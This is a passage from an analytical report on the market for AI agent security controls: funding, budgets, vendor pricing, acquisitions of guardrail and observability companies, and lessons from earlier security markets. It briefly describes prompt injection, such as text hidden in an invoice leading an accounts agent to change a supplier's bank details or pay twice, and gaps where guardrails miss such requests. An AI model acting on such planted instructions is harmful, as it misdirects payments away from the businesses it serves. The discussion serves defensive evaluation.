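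Gateways for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have attracted especially little money. Software Strategies Blog (2026) calculated in March that ten agent security startups had raised $3.6 billion in total, while disclosed funding for MCP security was $40 million. Most of the MCP tools in the Agent Security Index are open source, and investors may see little point in funding a company whose customers can get a similar tool for free. The $40 million excludes larger companies that sell an MCP gateway as part of a bigger product.

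Investors' decisions depend partly on who is expected to buy. In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, Zorz (2026) reports that Jonathan Care, the KuppingerCole analyst who sorted AI defences by layer, advises founders to show investors "a buyer with a budget line". This is one analyst's advice, not a study of how investors choose, but it describes how market categories could affect what gets built long before any customer compares products. For example, a founder building a payee check for AI agents that handle accounts would have to explain whether the security or finance department would pay for it.

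### Whose budget it is

Care saw a similar problem at Gartner, while responsible for defining the market for fraud prevention. The payments, risk and IT teams shared the problem at first, and "nobody owned the budget", Care told Zorz. Vendors sold separate pieces, such as a tool that recognised a customer's device or a set of rules for suspicious purchases. The market formed once buyers realised they needed to combine these signals and make a decision at the moment of the transaction. Care expects the same to happen with agents, and thinks the surviving category will be products that decide, as an agent acts, what it may do and on whose behalf.

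Some companies now budget for agent security. In *CISOs Have Budget for AI Security*, Storm, Bartus and Wang surveyed 45 security leaders in spring 2026 for the venture capital firm Felicis. Of these, 78% had a dedicated budget for securing AI, usually between $100,000 and $1 million. Their most common worries were data leaking into AI tools (56%), employees using AI without approval (53%) and agents with too many permissions (47%). Usage control, guardrails and identity products address all three, so vendors in those categories have customers who need their products and can afford them.

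The survey is weak evidence about companies in general. Even if Felicis had picked the 45 respondents at random, the true share with a dedicated budget could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. Felicis also has a stake in the outcome. It concludes that the best opportunity is in governing agents as they run, and has invested in Runlayer, one of the companies respondents named most often. Because everyone surveyed worked in security, the survey doesn't measure how much finance, engineering or compliance departments pay.

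BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports a larger survey, of 302 heads of security, which BCG ran with the expert network GLG in March. Of these, 46% expected to spend more on identity and access management in 2026, 39% on observability and 32% on backup and recovery. These categories cover ordinary computer systems as well as agents. BCG also asked a group of 70 which controls they used for AI systems, agents and other non-human accounts. Of their organisations, 23% monitored and logged agents, 17% had guardrails for agents' actions and 13% governed non-human identities. Those percentages are only about 16, 12 and 9 organisations, so the order could easily change in another sample.

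BCG's survey listed ten controls, including insurance against agents' mistakes but not rollback, the ability to undo what an agent has done. A vendor that used the survey to plan its products would find no sign of demand for rollback, because respondents couldn't choose it.

Much of the money for agents may also come out of existing budgets. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* projects that agentic products will more than triple their share of security budgets, to 15%, within three years, while the budgets grow by only about 2.5% a year. It also projects that most of this spending will go to identity, governance and data. If so, the people who already buy identity software will control a large part of the agent money and will probably spend it on more identity software. To fund a control that has no existing budget, buyers would have to take money from one that does.

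Estimates of how fast budgets are growing vary so much that none deserves much trust on its own. McKinsey puts growth at 2.5% a year, while respondents to the *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) by ISG, a technology research firm, reported an average increase of 5% for 2026. Gartner forecasts 13.6% for the whole market. In a survey of 750 IT decision-makers commissioned by the security software company Exabeam, 74% expected growth of at least 10%. These surveys reached different kinds of company and asked different questions, but a vendor that sells to security teams also benefits when those teams believe everyone else is spending more.

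Respondents to Exabeam's survey named AI as both the main reason their budgets were growing and the first thing they would cut (Tarre, 2026, *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list*). This result doesn't obviously help Exabeam. The answers may concern AI tools for security teams more than controls on agents. Still, a vendor deciding whether to spend two years on a difficult control has to consider whether customers will still have the budget for it when it is ready.

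The surveys omit the most important purchase for the accounts agent. If the finance department's accounting software includes a duplicate-payment check, neither a survey of security chiefs nor a forecast of security spending would count its cost.

### How vendors charge

A vendor's pricing also affects which controls are worth building. The evidence on prices is thin, because only 17 of the 83 tools that the Agent Security Index listed in October had a public price with a dollar amount, and 38 had no public price. Observability vendors were the most open, with prices missing for three of 12 tools. The incentives in the following table are therefore inferred from how each pricing model works, not from evidence of what vendors have done.

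| The vendor charges | It earns more when | It has a reason to build | It has little reason to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per user | More employees need access | Screens for reviewing and approving agents' work | Controls for agents that run without staff |
| Per agent | The company registers more agents | Discovery of unapproved agents; a separate identity for each | Tools that merge or retire agents |
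| Per call | Agents make more calls | Fast checks on every call | Limits on repeated or unnecessary calls |
| By volume of traces | The company records more, in more detail | Detailed recording, long storage | Ways to record less; prevention it can't charge for |
| Nothing extra (bundled) | Customers stay or buy a bigger licence | Controls that help to sell the main product | Controls for rivals' agents |

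Charging per agent fits one good security practice, giving every agent its own identity, which Eftsure and others recommend. Charging per user may do some harm, because a company that needs a paid licence for every person who approves payments will want few approvers, and each will have more invoices to check.

Charging by volume gives observability vendors a more immediate reason to record extra detail than to prevent mistakes. Suppose a vendor charges two cents to record the accounts agent's handling of one invoice (the prices here are made up). If the agent pays the €4,200 invoice twice, the vendor earns another two cents. The risk of losing an unhappy customer far outweighs those two cents, so the vendor has no reason to want duplicate payments. But it also earns nothing extra for preventing the second payment and saving the company €4,200, unless it charges separately for the warning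 or the warning attracts more customers. A new way to record more detail, by contrast, brings in money from existing customers immediately.

When a vendor charges by volume, buyers save money by recording less, even though the vendor would gladly store more. Recording the full text of every email and invoice might raise the price from 2 to 20 cents per invoice, or from €200 to €2,000 a month for a company with 10,000 invoices. A manager can save that €1,800 by turning off full-text recording, but the log will then omit any instructions hidden in the text. Buyers may therefore record less than an investigator would want.

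Many products record problems without fixing them, and pricing is probably not the main reason. Venture in Security's *AI is one of the two monumental shifts in cyber today*, a newsletter essay, describes the same pattern in earlier security products, whatever their pricing. Vendors showed security teams what was wrong with their systems, and the already overstretched teams then had to persuade other departments to fix it. A product usually needs only read access to find a fault, but it needs permission to change the system to fix one, and the vendor may be blamed if the change breaks something.

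Bundling is the best documented of the five arrangements. Microsoft, for example, reserves Entra's more protective agent controls for paid tiers, which helps sell the more expensive licence. Buyers seem to like bundles. In *Cybersecurity Tools*, part of a survey by Darktrace, which sells a security platform, 93% of respondents preferred to buy new security capabilities as part of a broader platform, up from 87% a year earlier. BCG found that 39% of the security chiefs it surveyed used AI tools from large cloud providers, which it attributes to easier integration and a single bill for cloud services.

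A bundled control can reach thousands of companies that would never have bought it separately, but it then barely shows up in spending data. BCG (2025) noted that security chiefs planned to spend less on several basic services, including backup and recovery, and that many of these came bundled into broader products. Low spending on a control may therefore mean either that nobody wants it or that nearly everyone already has it.

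An independent vendor can't charge for a control that looks similar to one bundled into another product. If an accounting program includes a basic duplicate check, a startup can't sell one that is only slightly better. Its check would need to catch something the free one misses, such as the same €4,200 bill arriving under two different invoice numbers.

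## What acquisitions and built-in controls changed

A startup that can't compete with a free version of its check can still sell itself to a larger company. In autumn 2025, Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight security vendors that had spent more than $2 billion on AI security startups in 18 months. Companies that make AI agents have since started buying too, including OpenAI and Harvey, which makes agents for legal work.

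### The deals

Most of the prices below come from Forrester or from Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026). A tilde marks an estimate or an approximate figure.

| Category | Company bought | Buyer | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and model testing | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | ~$500 million |
| Guardrails and model testing | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed July 2025 | $650 million or ~$500 million (sources differ) |
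| Guardrails and model testing | Pangea | CrowdStrike | Announced September 2025 | $260 million |
| Guardrails and model testing | CalypsoAI | F5 | 2025 (one source gives January 2026) | $180 million |
| Guardrails and model testing | Lakera | Check Point | Completed late 2025 | ~$190 million or ~$300 million (sources differ) |
| Guardrails and model testing | Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | Undisclosed |
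| Guardrails and model testing | Guardrails AI | Harvey | Announced September 2026 | No confirmed price |
| Identity | CyberArk | Palo Alto Networks | Completed February 2026 | ~$25 billion |
| Identity | Veza | ServiceNow | By March 2026 | ~$1 billion |
| Identity | Astrix | Cisco | 2026 | No confirmed price |
| Identity | Oasis Security | Cyera | Completed September 2026 | $1 billion |
| Observability | Chronosphere | Palo Alto Networks | By March 2026 | $3.35 billion |
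| Observability | Arize | Dynatrace | Completed October 2026 | No confirmed price |

The best figure for Lakera comes from its buyer, Check Point, which reported paying about $190 million in net cash, well below Forrester's estimate of about $300 million. Net cash excludes any money Lakera already held and may exclude shares or later payments to staff, so the two figures could partly measure different things. For Protect AI, Forrester gives $650 million and Software Strategies Blog gives a range of $500 million to $700 million. The blog also dates F5's announcement to January 2026, which can't be right because Forrester had listed the deal before November 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) confirms the Promptfoo deal but reports that the companies didn't disclose the terms.

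The identity deals are worth far more than the rest. Palo Alto Networks spent roughly $29 billion on CyberArk, Chronosphere and Protect AI, but only about 2% of that went to Protect AI, the only one of the three that started in AI security. However, these prices are a poor measure of demand for agent controls, because CyberArk was protecting administrators' passwords and accounts long before companies had AI agents, and Palo Alto Networks was paying for that business as well.

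Ranking the categories by acquisitions gives a different order. In October 2026, the Agent Security Index had acquisition records for six of its 12 observability tools, six of 16 guardrails, four of 15 identity products and one of 14 MCP gateways and scanners. Of the 23 records across all categories, 14 date from 2026. Buyers may have acquired few MCP tools because MCP is only two years old. Open-source licences don't explain the difference, since most of the observability tools have open-source editions too.

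Forrester thinks the acquirers wanted staff and a faster route to market but, above all, didn't want to be the only major vendor without an AI security story. Grigg described security buyers who copy one another to avoid blame, and the vendors seem to be doing the same. A vendor with that motive needs to own a guardrail even if nobody knows how well guardrails work. Founders can also see that no acquirer in the table bought a product that checks who owns a bank account, which gives those who hope to sell to a security company one more reason to build something else.

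An acquisition can also make an unprofitable control worth selling, because the acquirer has more customers. Palo Alto Networks had 75,000 customers and nearly ten times as many core salespeople as CyberArk, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*. In the earlier made-up example, a control against fake invoices earned its vendor €100 a year per customer and cost €1 million a year, so a startup with 1,000 customers would lose €900,000 a year on it. The control would break even with 10,000 customers, or about 13% of Palo Alto Networks' total, without any change in the law. The company might still not build it, because many of those customers have no accounts agent and its engineers could probably bring in more money by working on something that each customer values at €2,000.

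### Four products after the sale

Check Point now sells Lakera Guard as Check Point AI Guardrails. Check Point's privacy data sheet (2026) gives both names and lists the data the product processes, including prompts, the developer's instructions to the model, information about tools, and the model's output. Customers can send this data to Check Point's cloud or run the product on their own servers.

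Check Point has also added Lakera's technology to products it already sold. Check Point's *Expanding CloudGuard* credits Lakera's team with helping add protection for generative AI to the company's web application firewall. ChannelE2E reported that firms that manage security for other companies would be able to offer Lakera's guardrails from the Check Point portal they already used.

The guardrail still works with other companies' models, though what it inspects depends on how a customer connects it. Bifrost, another company's gateway, converts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats into a single format and sends them to Check Point for screening. If the customer wants answers screened too, the gateway holds back a streamed answer until it is complete, according to Bifrost's documentation.

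The connection through LiteLLM, another gateway, has larger gaps. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* describes a test in which a request reached the model even though the request's instructions field contained text that the guardrail should have blocked. LiteLLM also hasn't verified that the connection covers MCP tool calls or messages between agents. Check Point's guardrail can screen tool calls, but a company that connects it through LiteLLM shouldn't assume that it will inspect the accounts agent's request to pay €4,200.

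It is unclear whether Lakera Guard still has a free version. Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, a guide for software security teams, lists a free tier in its comparison. But it also describes Lakera Guard as cloud-only, which Check Point's data sheet contradicts, so the entry may be out of date.

LLM Guard, an open-source guardrail, changed owners twice. Protect AI bought LLM Guard's original developer, Laiyer AI, in January 2024. Protect AI (2024) reported more than 2.5 million downloads a month and promised a commercial version with extra features, while the original remained free. Palo Alto Networks then bought Protect AI. RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025) reported that the technology and staff would become part of Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security product.

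LLM Guard has been archived, as reported. Its repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to Ben in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post for the rival vendor Grepture. Cankurt adds that Protect AI has stopped maintaining the detection models as well as the code. People can still install LLM Guard, and its licence lets anyone copy and change it. Its filter for forbidden phrases will work as well next year as it does now, but its prompt injection classifier will probably become less effective because attackers keep changing their wording and nobody at Protect AI is retraining it. Ben recommends moving such checks to a gateway, where they cover every program that sends its traffic through it, but Grepture sells a gateway and so has a commercial interest in recommending one.

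Palo Alto Networks may not have caused the decline, since LLM Guard's last release came out in May 2025, two months before the company completed its purchase. Open-source guardrails can also go unmaintained without an acquisition. Vigil's developers, for example, stopped changing its code before any of the deals in the table took place.

Guardrails AI had already closed part of its service when Harvey bought it. Its open-source framework runs validators, which are small checks on a model's input or output, and some of them relied on models running on the company's servers. Guardrails AI scheduled those servers to shut down on 6 August 2026, so users had to run the models themselves or host them elsewhere. At the same time, it made the validators public packages that anyone could install without an account.

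A month later, Harvey (2026) announced that the founders and their team would join its product and engineering staff. The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* also reported the deal. Harvey wants the team's expertise for its agents, which spend hours or days on legal work. The framework had more than 250,000 downloads a month at the time, and Harvey didn't promise in its announcement to maintain it.

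An accounting software company could buy a startup that checks payments, put the check next to the invoices and supplier records, and sell it to finance departments that already pay for the software. But businesses that use other accounting software might then no longer be able to buy the check.

Promptfoo is a tool for testing agents before a company deploys them. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for building and running agents, and would continue the open-source project. In June, OpenAI (2026) began winding down its own testing product, Evals, and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo. The open-source tool had a new release on 25 October, according to the Agent Security Index. Companies can send up to 10,000 test requests a month for free.

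Michael D'Angelo, one of Promptfoo's two founders, also promised that it would keep working with other companies' models, in a post quoted in CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*. OpenAI could keep that promise and still offer the best new features in Frontier first. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* noted that OpenAI gave no timetable for moving features there.

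Commercial incentives might explain why Promptfoo's free version has done better than LLM Guard's. A free testing tool can bring developers to OpenAI, whereas a free guardrail competes with Prisma AIRS. NVIDIA is in a similar position to OpenAI because it sells more chips when companies run more agents, and it still maintains the free NeMo Guardrails. But a few products are not enough evidence to confirm this explanation, and LLM Guard's 35 scanners may simply have been expensive to maintain. Ben lists other products that stalled or closed after a sale, including Helicone, now in maintenance mode, and Humanloop, which closed after joining Anthropic.

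The acquisitions don't seem to have made prices harder to find. In November, Agent Security Index's *AI agent runtime security platforms in 2026* (2026) listed no public price for Prisma AIRS, and Cisco sold AI Defense through sales staff, apart from a free edition for red teaming. But Zenity, Noma Security and HiddenLayer, which had not been acquired, didn't publish prices either. Enkrypt AI did, with plans at $149 and $1,499 a month, although the developer platform Anaconda had already acquired it, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reported in August.

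### Where the controls ended up

Acquirers mostly planned to put new controls next to the products they already sold. Cisco makes network equipment, and its AI Defense applies guardrails at the network layer, according to the Agent Security Index. CrowdStrike, best known for software that protects laptops and servers, bought Pangea to add AI detection to that platform. The index suggests CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian product for agents on employees' laptops. F5, which manages traffic to web applications, planned to add CalypsoAI's defences to its application security products. In its latest annual results, Palo Alto Networks treats "Network & AI Security" as a single platform.

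A control's location determines which agents it can stop. Software on employees' laptops can catch a programming agent that tries to delete files there, but it may miss an accounts agent that runs in the cloud. A control on the company's network will also miss the accounts agent if all the agent's traffic stays inside the cloud provider.

However, the acquirer's main product may not have determined where a control runs. Network companies presumably look for startups whose technology suits a network. Forrester's list also gives the purpose of each deal at the time, and engineers may have built something else later. Lakera's guardrail is still a service that developers can call from their own software, though Check Point has given customers more places to run it.

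Some controls have also ended up outside the acquirer's main product. In October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry, an open-source set of tools for finding multi-step attacks in agents' traces. Cisco says AI Defense already uses them. A year earlier, Care had found that systems were largely unprotected against such attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing GenAI with AI Runtime Security and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails* explains how developers can call the company's scanning service from inside NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit.

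To find out what the acquisitions changed, researchers would need to follow both acquired startups and similar independent ones. The deal record doesn't provide that comparison. Zenity, Noma and HiddenLayer would be obvious candidates for the independent group, but the reasons they stayed independent might also affect what they build. Acquirers also disclose little about results. Palo Alto Networks combines AI security with network security, so outsiders can't tell how much customers pay for Protect AI's technology or how many use it.

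Acquisitions are combining market categories. In October, Palo Alto Networks added MCP guardrails to the Prisma AIRS gateway and released an agent identity product on the same platform. A security team can now get guardrails, a gateway and agent identity from one vendor. The vendor could also include a useful control that has no budget of its own, such as a duplicate-payment check, but security customers are unlikely to ask for that one.

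### Controls built into platforms

Companies that supply models, clouds and agent platforms also build controls themselves. Some of these work with rivals' products:

| Supplier | Example | What it does | Does it cover other companies' products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Agent 365 | Finds and manages a company's agents | Yes, with weaker controls |
| Amazon | Bedrock Guardrails | Filters text going into and out of models | Yes, if a developer sends it the text |
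| Google | Model Armor | Screens prompts and responses | Yes, if a developer sends it the text |
| Salesforce | Einstein Trust Layer | Masks personal data and checks responses | It covers outside models called through Salesforce |
| OpenAI | Frontier | Manages agents' guardrails and access to data | Its testing tool, Promptfoo, can test rivals' models |
| Anthropic | Permission settings in Claude Code | Ask a person before the agent runs commands or edits files | No |

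Text filters are the easiest controls to extend to a rival's agent. A developer can send the text of the printing firm's invoice to Amazon's guardrail and get a result, whichever model will read the invoice. Stopping an action is harder, because the control must either run inside the other company's agent loop or have power over the agent's credentials. Claude Code can pause before it runs a command because Anthropic wrote its loop, but that doesn't help with an agent that runs on Salesforce.

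In March 2026, Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a security company whose products cover several cloud providers. Wiz is now a built-in control for AI systems on Google's cloud but an independent one for those on rival clouds such as Amazon's.

Independent vendors can struggle to compete with built-in controls even when those controls aren't free. Microsoft charges $15 per user per month for Agent 365, according to Software Strategies Blog. Ultra Security, an independent vendor in the Agent Security Index, checks each action against a company's rules and charges $1 per 1,000 actions. If an accounts agent handled 10,000 invoices a month and took six actions on each, Ultra Security would charge at most $60, while Agent 365 would cost $150 for a finance team of ten. The products do different jobs, so this isn't a fair test of value, but it suggests that an independent product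 can compete on price. But the company would still have to review the new supplier's security, negotiate a contract and manage another product.

Care expects bundling to end some product categories. In the interview with Zorz, Care said that standalone prompt injection detection was "on borrowed time" and that gateways and model providers' own guardrails would absorb it. Care also expects larger platforms to absorb model scanning and most tools that look for weak settings in AI systems. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, called guardrails and safety testing "table stakes" when explaining its purchase of the testing company Chatterbox Labs.

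Bundling should hurt independent guardrails more than independent duplicate-payment checks. Customers can't easily tell whether a separate guardrail catches more attacks than the bundled one, whereas a finance team can run both payment checks on last year's invoices and count the duplicates each one finds.

Investors are still funding independent products. Runlayer, which makes an MCP gateway, raised $30 million in June 2026, even though Microsoft and Google were already adding MCP features to their own products.

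### The case for and against independence

The argument for built-in controls is that the platform runs the agent's loop, so it has more information than an outside gateway and can act sooner. When the accounts agent asks to change a supplier's bank account, the platform can check whether the request came from an employee or from a sentence in the PDF, and refuse the change before anything leaves the platform. An outside gateway also adds a delay, as Bifrost does when it holds back streamed answers.

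Independent controls can cover agents from several companies, which is one reason Gartner recommends them. Suppose a business uses a Salesforce agent to approve refunds and a Microsoft agent to pay them. Each platform's control might find nothing wrong with its own agent's work, even if the two agents together refund the same customer twice. A control that covers both agents could compare the refunds.

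Independent vendors also have less reason to hide a platform's faults. A company that sells an accounts agent would lose sales if its own monitoring showed that the agent often paid the wrong supplier. Promptfoo raises the same concern because customers may use it to compare OpenAI's models with rivals'. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reported that OpenAI promised to keep Promptfoo open source under its existing licence. This offers some protection because competitors can read the code and check whether its tests favour OpenAI. OpenAI has also invited outside researchers to assess its models, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

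Independent vendors have their own conflicts of interest, though. A guardrail company has little reason to publicise the attacks it missed, and it gains customers when agents seem dangerous. A platform also has some reason to stop its agent from sending money to thieves, even if it would rather not discuss such thefts, because they hurt its reputation. Independence makes it more likely that someone will report a platform's faults, but it doesn't ensure that the vendor's own product works.

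Most of the security acquisitions did not change this dispute. Check Point, CrowdStrike and F5 don't supply the accounts agents their customers use, so the controls they bought are still independent of those agents. OpenAI and Harvey bought controls for their own agents. ServiceNow, which bought Veza, also sells agents, so Veza's identity product is built-in for ServiceNow's agents and independent for other vendors' agents.

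Platforms can combine some of the advantages of both by letting outside products into the agent's loop. Claude Code, for example, can run a customer's own program before each tool call and let it block the call. In October, Noma connected its monitoring product to NVIDIA's OpenShell sandboxes. The platform still decides what information to share and could withdraw access. But if Microsoft showed outside vendors the supplier's name and account number before each payment and let them block the payment, a company with reliable data on who owns each bank account could sell a payee check for accounts agents without building a gateway or an agent platform.

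## What happened in earlier security markets

Several earlier security markets went through what the market for agent controls is going through now. Investors funded a rush of startups, larger companies bought them, and analysts renamed the remaining products. Enough time has passed to see which protections customers ended up with, so these histories offer some evidence on whether missing agent controls will appear on their own as the market matures.

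### Cloud access security brokers

In the early 2010s, employees put company files into services such as Dropbox and Salesforce, often without telling the IT department. Cloud access security brokers (CASBs) detected and controlled that use. Some brokers sat between the employee and the cloud service, much as a gateway sits between an agent and its tools, and could block an upload. Others connected directly to the cloud service and inspected files already stored there.

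TechTarget's *The CASB market is (nearly) gone but not forgotten* describes a market that took off in 2015 with plenty of venture capital and enthusiastic customers. By late 2017, larger companies had bought most of the startups:

| Company bought | Buyer | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adallom | Microsoft | July 2015 | $250–320 million (press reports) |
| Perspecsys | Blue Coat | July 2015 | Undisclosed |
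| Elastica | Blue Coat | November 2015 | $280 million |
| CloudLock | Cisco | June 2016 | $293 million |
| Palerra | Oracle | September 2016 | Undisclosed |
| FireLayers | Proofpoint | October 2016 | Undisclosed |
| Skyfence | Forcepoint | February 2017 | ~$40 million |
| Skyhigh Networks | McAfee | November 2017 | Undisclosed |

TechTarget named three vendors that were still independent: Netskope, Bitglass and CipherCloud. Other companies bought Bitglass and CipherCloud in 2021. Netskope stayed independent and now sells an MCP gateway.

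Other security categories followed the same pattern. ramimac.me's *AST and SPM* (2024) lists 17 acquisitions between 2018 and 2024 of companies that looked for weak settings in cloud accounts. The post argues that a first version of such a product is fairly easy to build and to fit into a buyer's platform. The startups then struggle to grow on their own because the platforms already offer something good enough. The post concedes that this could be confirmation bias. It also names Wiz, which Google has since bought, as an exception that became too good for the platforms to ignore.

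Gartner then reorganised the category. Ganguli, a former Gartner analyst who had moved to Zscaler, a vendor in the new category, recounts the history in *Security Service Edge (SSE) Reflects a Changing Market* (2022). In 2019, Gartner introduced the secure access service edge (SASE), which combined the networks that link a company's offices with security services run from the cloud. Buying SASE required the networking and security teams to coordinate. Gartner later split off the security half as the security service edge (SSE), a platform that includes a CASB along with web filtering, data protection and remote access. Ganguli attributes the split to client demand. The split also created a product that a security team could buy with its own budget.

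The main functions of a CASB survived. SSE platforms still enforce rules on which cloud services employees use and what data they send there. The clearest candidate for a lost function is encryption that the cloud provider can't undo. Perspecsys and CipherCloud specialised in scrambling or replacing sensitive data before it reached a service such as Salesforce, so that the service never held a readable copy. Ganguli's list of SSE functions has no separate entry for this. The technique had drawbacks, because a service can't properly sort or search names it can't read, and cloud providers later offered their own encryption. But built-in encryption usually leaves the provider's software handling readable data. Microsoft and Oracle, which each bought a CASB and sell cloud services, had little reason to promote a control meant to keep readable data from cloud providers.

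Some customers also lost independent monitoring of Microsoft's cloud services. Adallom had provided it as an outside company, but once Microsoft owned Adallom, the same technology became a built-in control.

Agent controls have followed this pattern so far. In November 2026, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler AI, which makes observability software for agents, and Dreadnode, which tests agents before deployment (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). If the pattern continues, agent inventories and text filters should survive inside larger platforms. The functions most at risk are those that protect a customer from the platform.

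However, the agent market is moving faster. Gartner introduced SASE about four years after the first deal in the table, so customers had some time to find out which CASB functions they needed. Gartner named guardian agents as a category before most companies had deployed more than a few agents. About 15 months after buying a guardrail company, Palo Alto Networks was selling guardrails, a gateway and agent identity on one platform. Vendors are therefore deciding what to bundle before customers have had many agent failures to learn from.

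### Web application firewalls and the card companies' rule

A rule created much of the early market for web application firewalls, whereas no rule required companies to buy a CASB. These firewalls inspect requests to a website and block those that look like attacks. For example, an attacker might type a database command into a shop's search box, hoping the shop's database will run it. The firewall detects the command and drops the request.

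The rule comes from the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which Visa, Mastercard and other card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card payments. A new version in 2006 told businesses with public websites to either have specialists review all their custom code for common flaws or install a firewall in front of it. Doing one or the other was recommended until 30 June 2008 and required afterwards.

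A code review produces a list of flaws that programmers have to fix, and new code needs another review, whereas a company can buy a firewall and show it to an assessor. Vendors advertised their firewalls as the quick way to comply, and many businesses bought one. The 2022 version of the standard ended the choice between the two. Since 31 March 2025, businesses have had to run an automated tool that continually checks web traffic for attacks, which usually means a web application firewall.

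The rule gave vendors more reason to build the control by raising the number of buyers and what each would pay. But companies bought the firewall to pass an assessment, and a mediocre firewall passes as easily as an excellent one. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), a study of how companies buy security products, describes buyers as having an incentive to "solve immediate problems, do enough to comply". The standard also allows the firewall to raise alerts instead of blocking attacks, provided that staff investigate them immediately. Some companies prefer alerts because a firewall that blocks too much traffic turns away paying customers.

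It is hard to tell how much protection improved. Web application firewalls clearly helped in December 2021, when researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in logging software that a huge number of programs used. Firewall vendors released rules against it within hours, long before most companies could repair their systems. Attackers responded by splitting up the malicious command so that the rules wouldn't recognise it, and vendors had to keep updating the rules. The firewalls gave companies more time, but the lasting fix was to repair the software.

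Attackers can also use a firewall to break in. In 2019, an attacker exploited a misconfigured web application firewall at the American bank Capital One. The attacker made the firewall request credentials from the bank's cloud provider, then used them to copy data on about 106 million people. The firewall had permission to read far more than it needed. This was another confused deputy, and a gateway that holds credentials for every payment tool an accounts agent uses could fail in the same way.

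The evidence is ambiguous on whether the standard as a whole prevents breaches. In 2015, Verizon reported that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant at the time of the breach. Compliance may have protected the companies that weren't breached, but investigators who know a company was breached will look much harder for violations than an assessor on a routine visit.

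Guardrails resemble web application firewalls in that both look for hostile text on its way to a program, and both have to trade missed attacks against false alarms. But the alternative that the card companies offered in 2006 doesn't carry over to agents. A programmer can find the line of code that passes a search term to the database and correct it, which stops that attack. An accounts agent decides what to do with "Please note our new bank details" by running a model, so there is no equivalent line to correct. The company that runs the agent usually can't retrain the model either, because the developer controls it. The company can limit what the agent is allowed to do, but it would have little reason to if a rule accepted the purchase of a guardrail as sufficient.

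Anderson's comparison of banks suggests that it is better to make companies pay for fraud, because the American banks that did so gained only from security that worked. PCI DSS includes penalties after a breach, but its firewall requirement rewards companies for owning a product. A law that required companies to own a control against fake invoices, instead of making them refund the victims, might only create demand for the cheapest control.

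### How endpoint detection overtook antivirus

Competition produced a better control for laptops and servers, which security vendors call endpoints, without a rule of this kind. Through the 1990s and 2000s, companies protected endpoints mainly with antivirus software, which compared each file with signatures, or patterns taken from known malicious programs. An attacker who changes a known program slightly may get past this check. The method also fails when an attacker uses a stolen password and the computer's own administrative tools, because there is no malicious file to detect.

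Endpoint detection and response (EDR) monitors behaviour instead. A small program on each computer records which programs start, what they change and where they connect. Suppose an employee opens an invoice in Word, and Word starts a command-line tool that downloads another program from an unfamiliar address. Each piece of software might be legitimate, but the sequence is suspicious. An EDR product can alert the security team, stop the download and cut the computer off from the network while someone investigates.

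The older vendors knew that signatures were failing. In 2014, a senior executive at Symantec, then the largest antivirus company, told the Wall Street Journal that antivirus was "dead" and caught only about 45% of attacks. Newer companies such as CrowdStrike and SentinelOne had already built their businesses on behavioural detection. Symantec and the other established vendors added it to their products, and Microsoft introduced its own version for Windows in 2016. Debate Security describes the same industry-wide shift towards monitoring, detection and response during the 2010s.

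Conditions favored competition. A company that suffered a break-in bore much of the loss itself, and it could see that its antivirus had missed the attack. It could install EDR without waiting for anyone else and run it alongside the old product for comparison. It also already had a budget for protecting endpoints, so the new vendors didn't have to persuade anyone to create one. A duplicate-payment check for accounts agents meets the first few of these conditions, but the security department, at least, has no existing budget for it.

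Endpoint detection and response (EDR) also shows that the security market doesn't always neglect response, because customers expect to be able to isolate a computer with it. This makes it more likely that response products for agents are scarce because the market is young, although isolating a laptop is much simpler than working out which of an agent's payments to reverse.

Most EDR products still use the antivirus method of checking files against known threats, because it is quick and takes little computing power. EDR also brought a new risk, since it has deep access to the computers it protects. On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The crashes disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world and stranded many travelers who had no contract with CrowdStrike.

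The lesson for agents is that watching actions can be more useful than searching for known bad text, and Gartner wants guardian agents to watch actions in roughly this way. But EDR vendors had an advantage that vendors of agent controls may lack. Windows notifies outside security programs when software starts or a file changes, and in 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would give rival security vendors the same access to Windows that its own products had. Model developers and agent platforms have made no comparable promise, and an independent vendor can't see the decision inside the model that led to an action such as a payment.

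### What buyers said about security products

Even after EDR had spread, many customers doubted that their security products worked. Joseph Hubback, an independent consultant, interviewed more than 100 people for Debate Security between April and September 2020. About half were heads of security, and the rest included vendors, executives, testers and officials. In the published study, 90% of interviewees thought there was a problem with how well security technology worked. *Most Security Product Buyers Aren't Getting Promised Results* (Shread, 2022) reports that Hubback made a stronger claim at a conference two years later, saying that 90% had reported products falling short of vendors' claims.

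These findings differ slightly, because a product can do everything its vendor promised and still be too weak. Many of the interviewees weren't buyers, so the phrase "90% of buyers" in the article's opening line is inaccurate.

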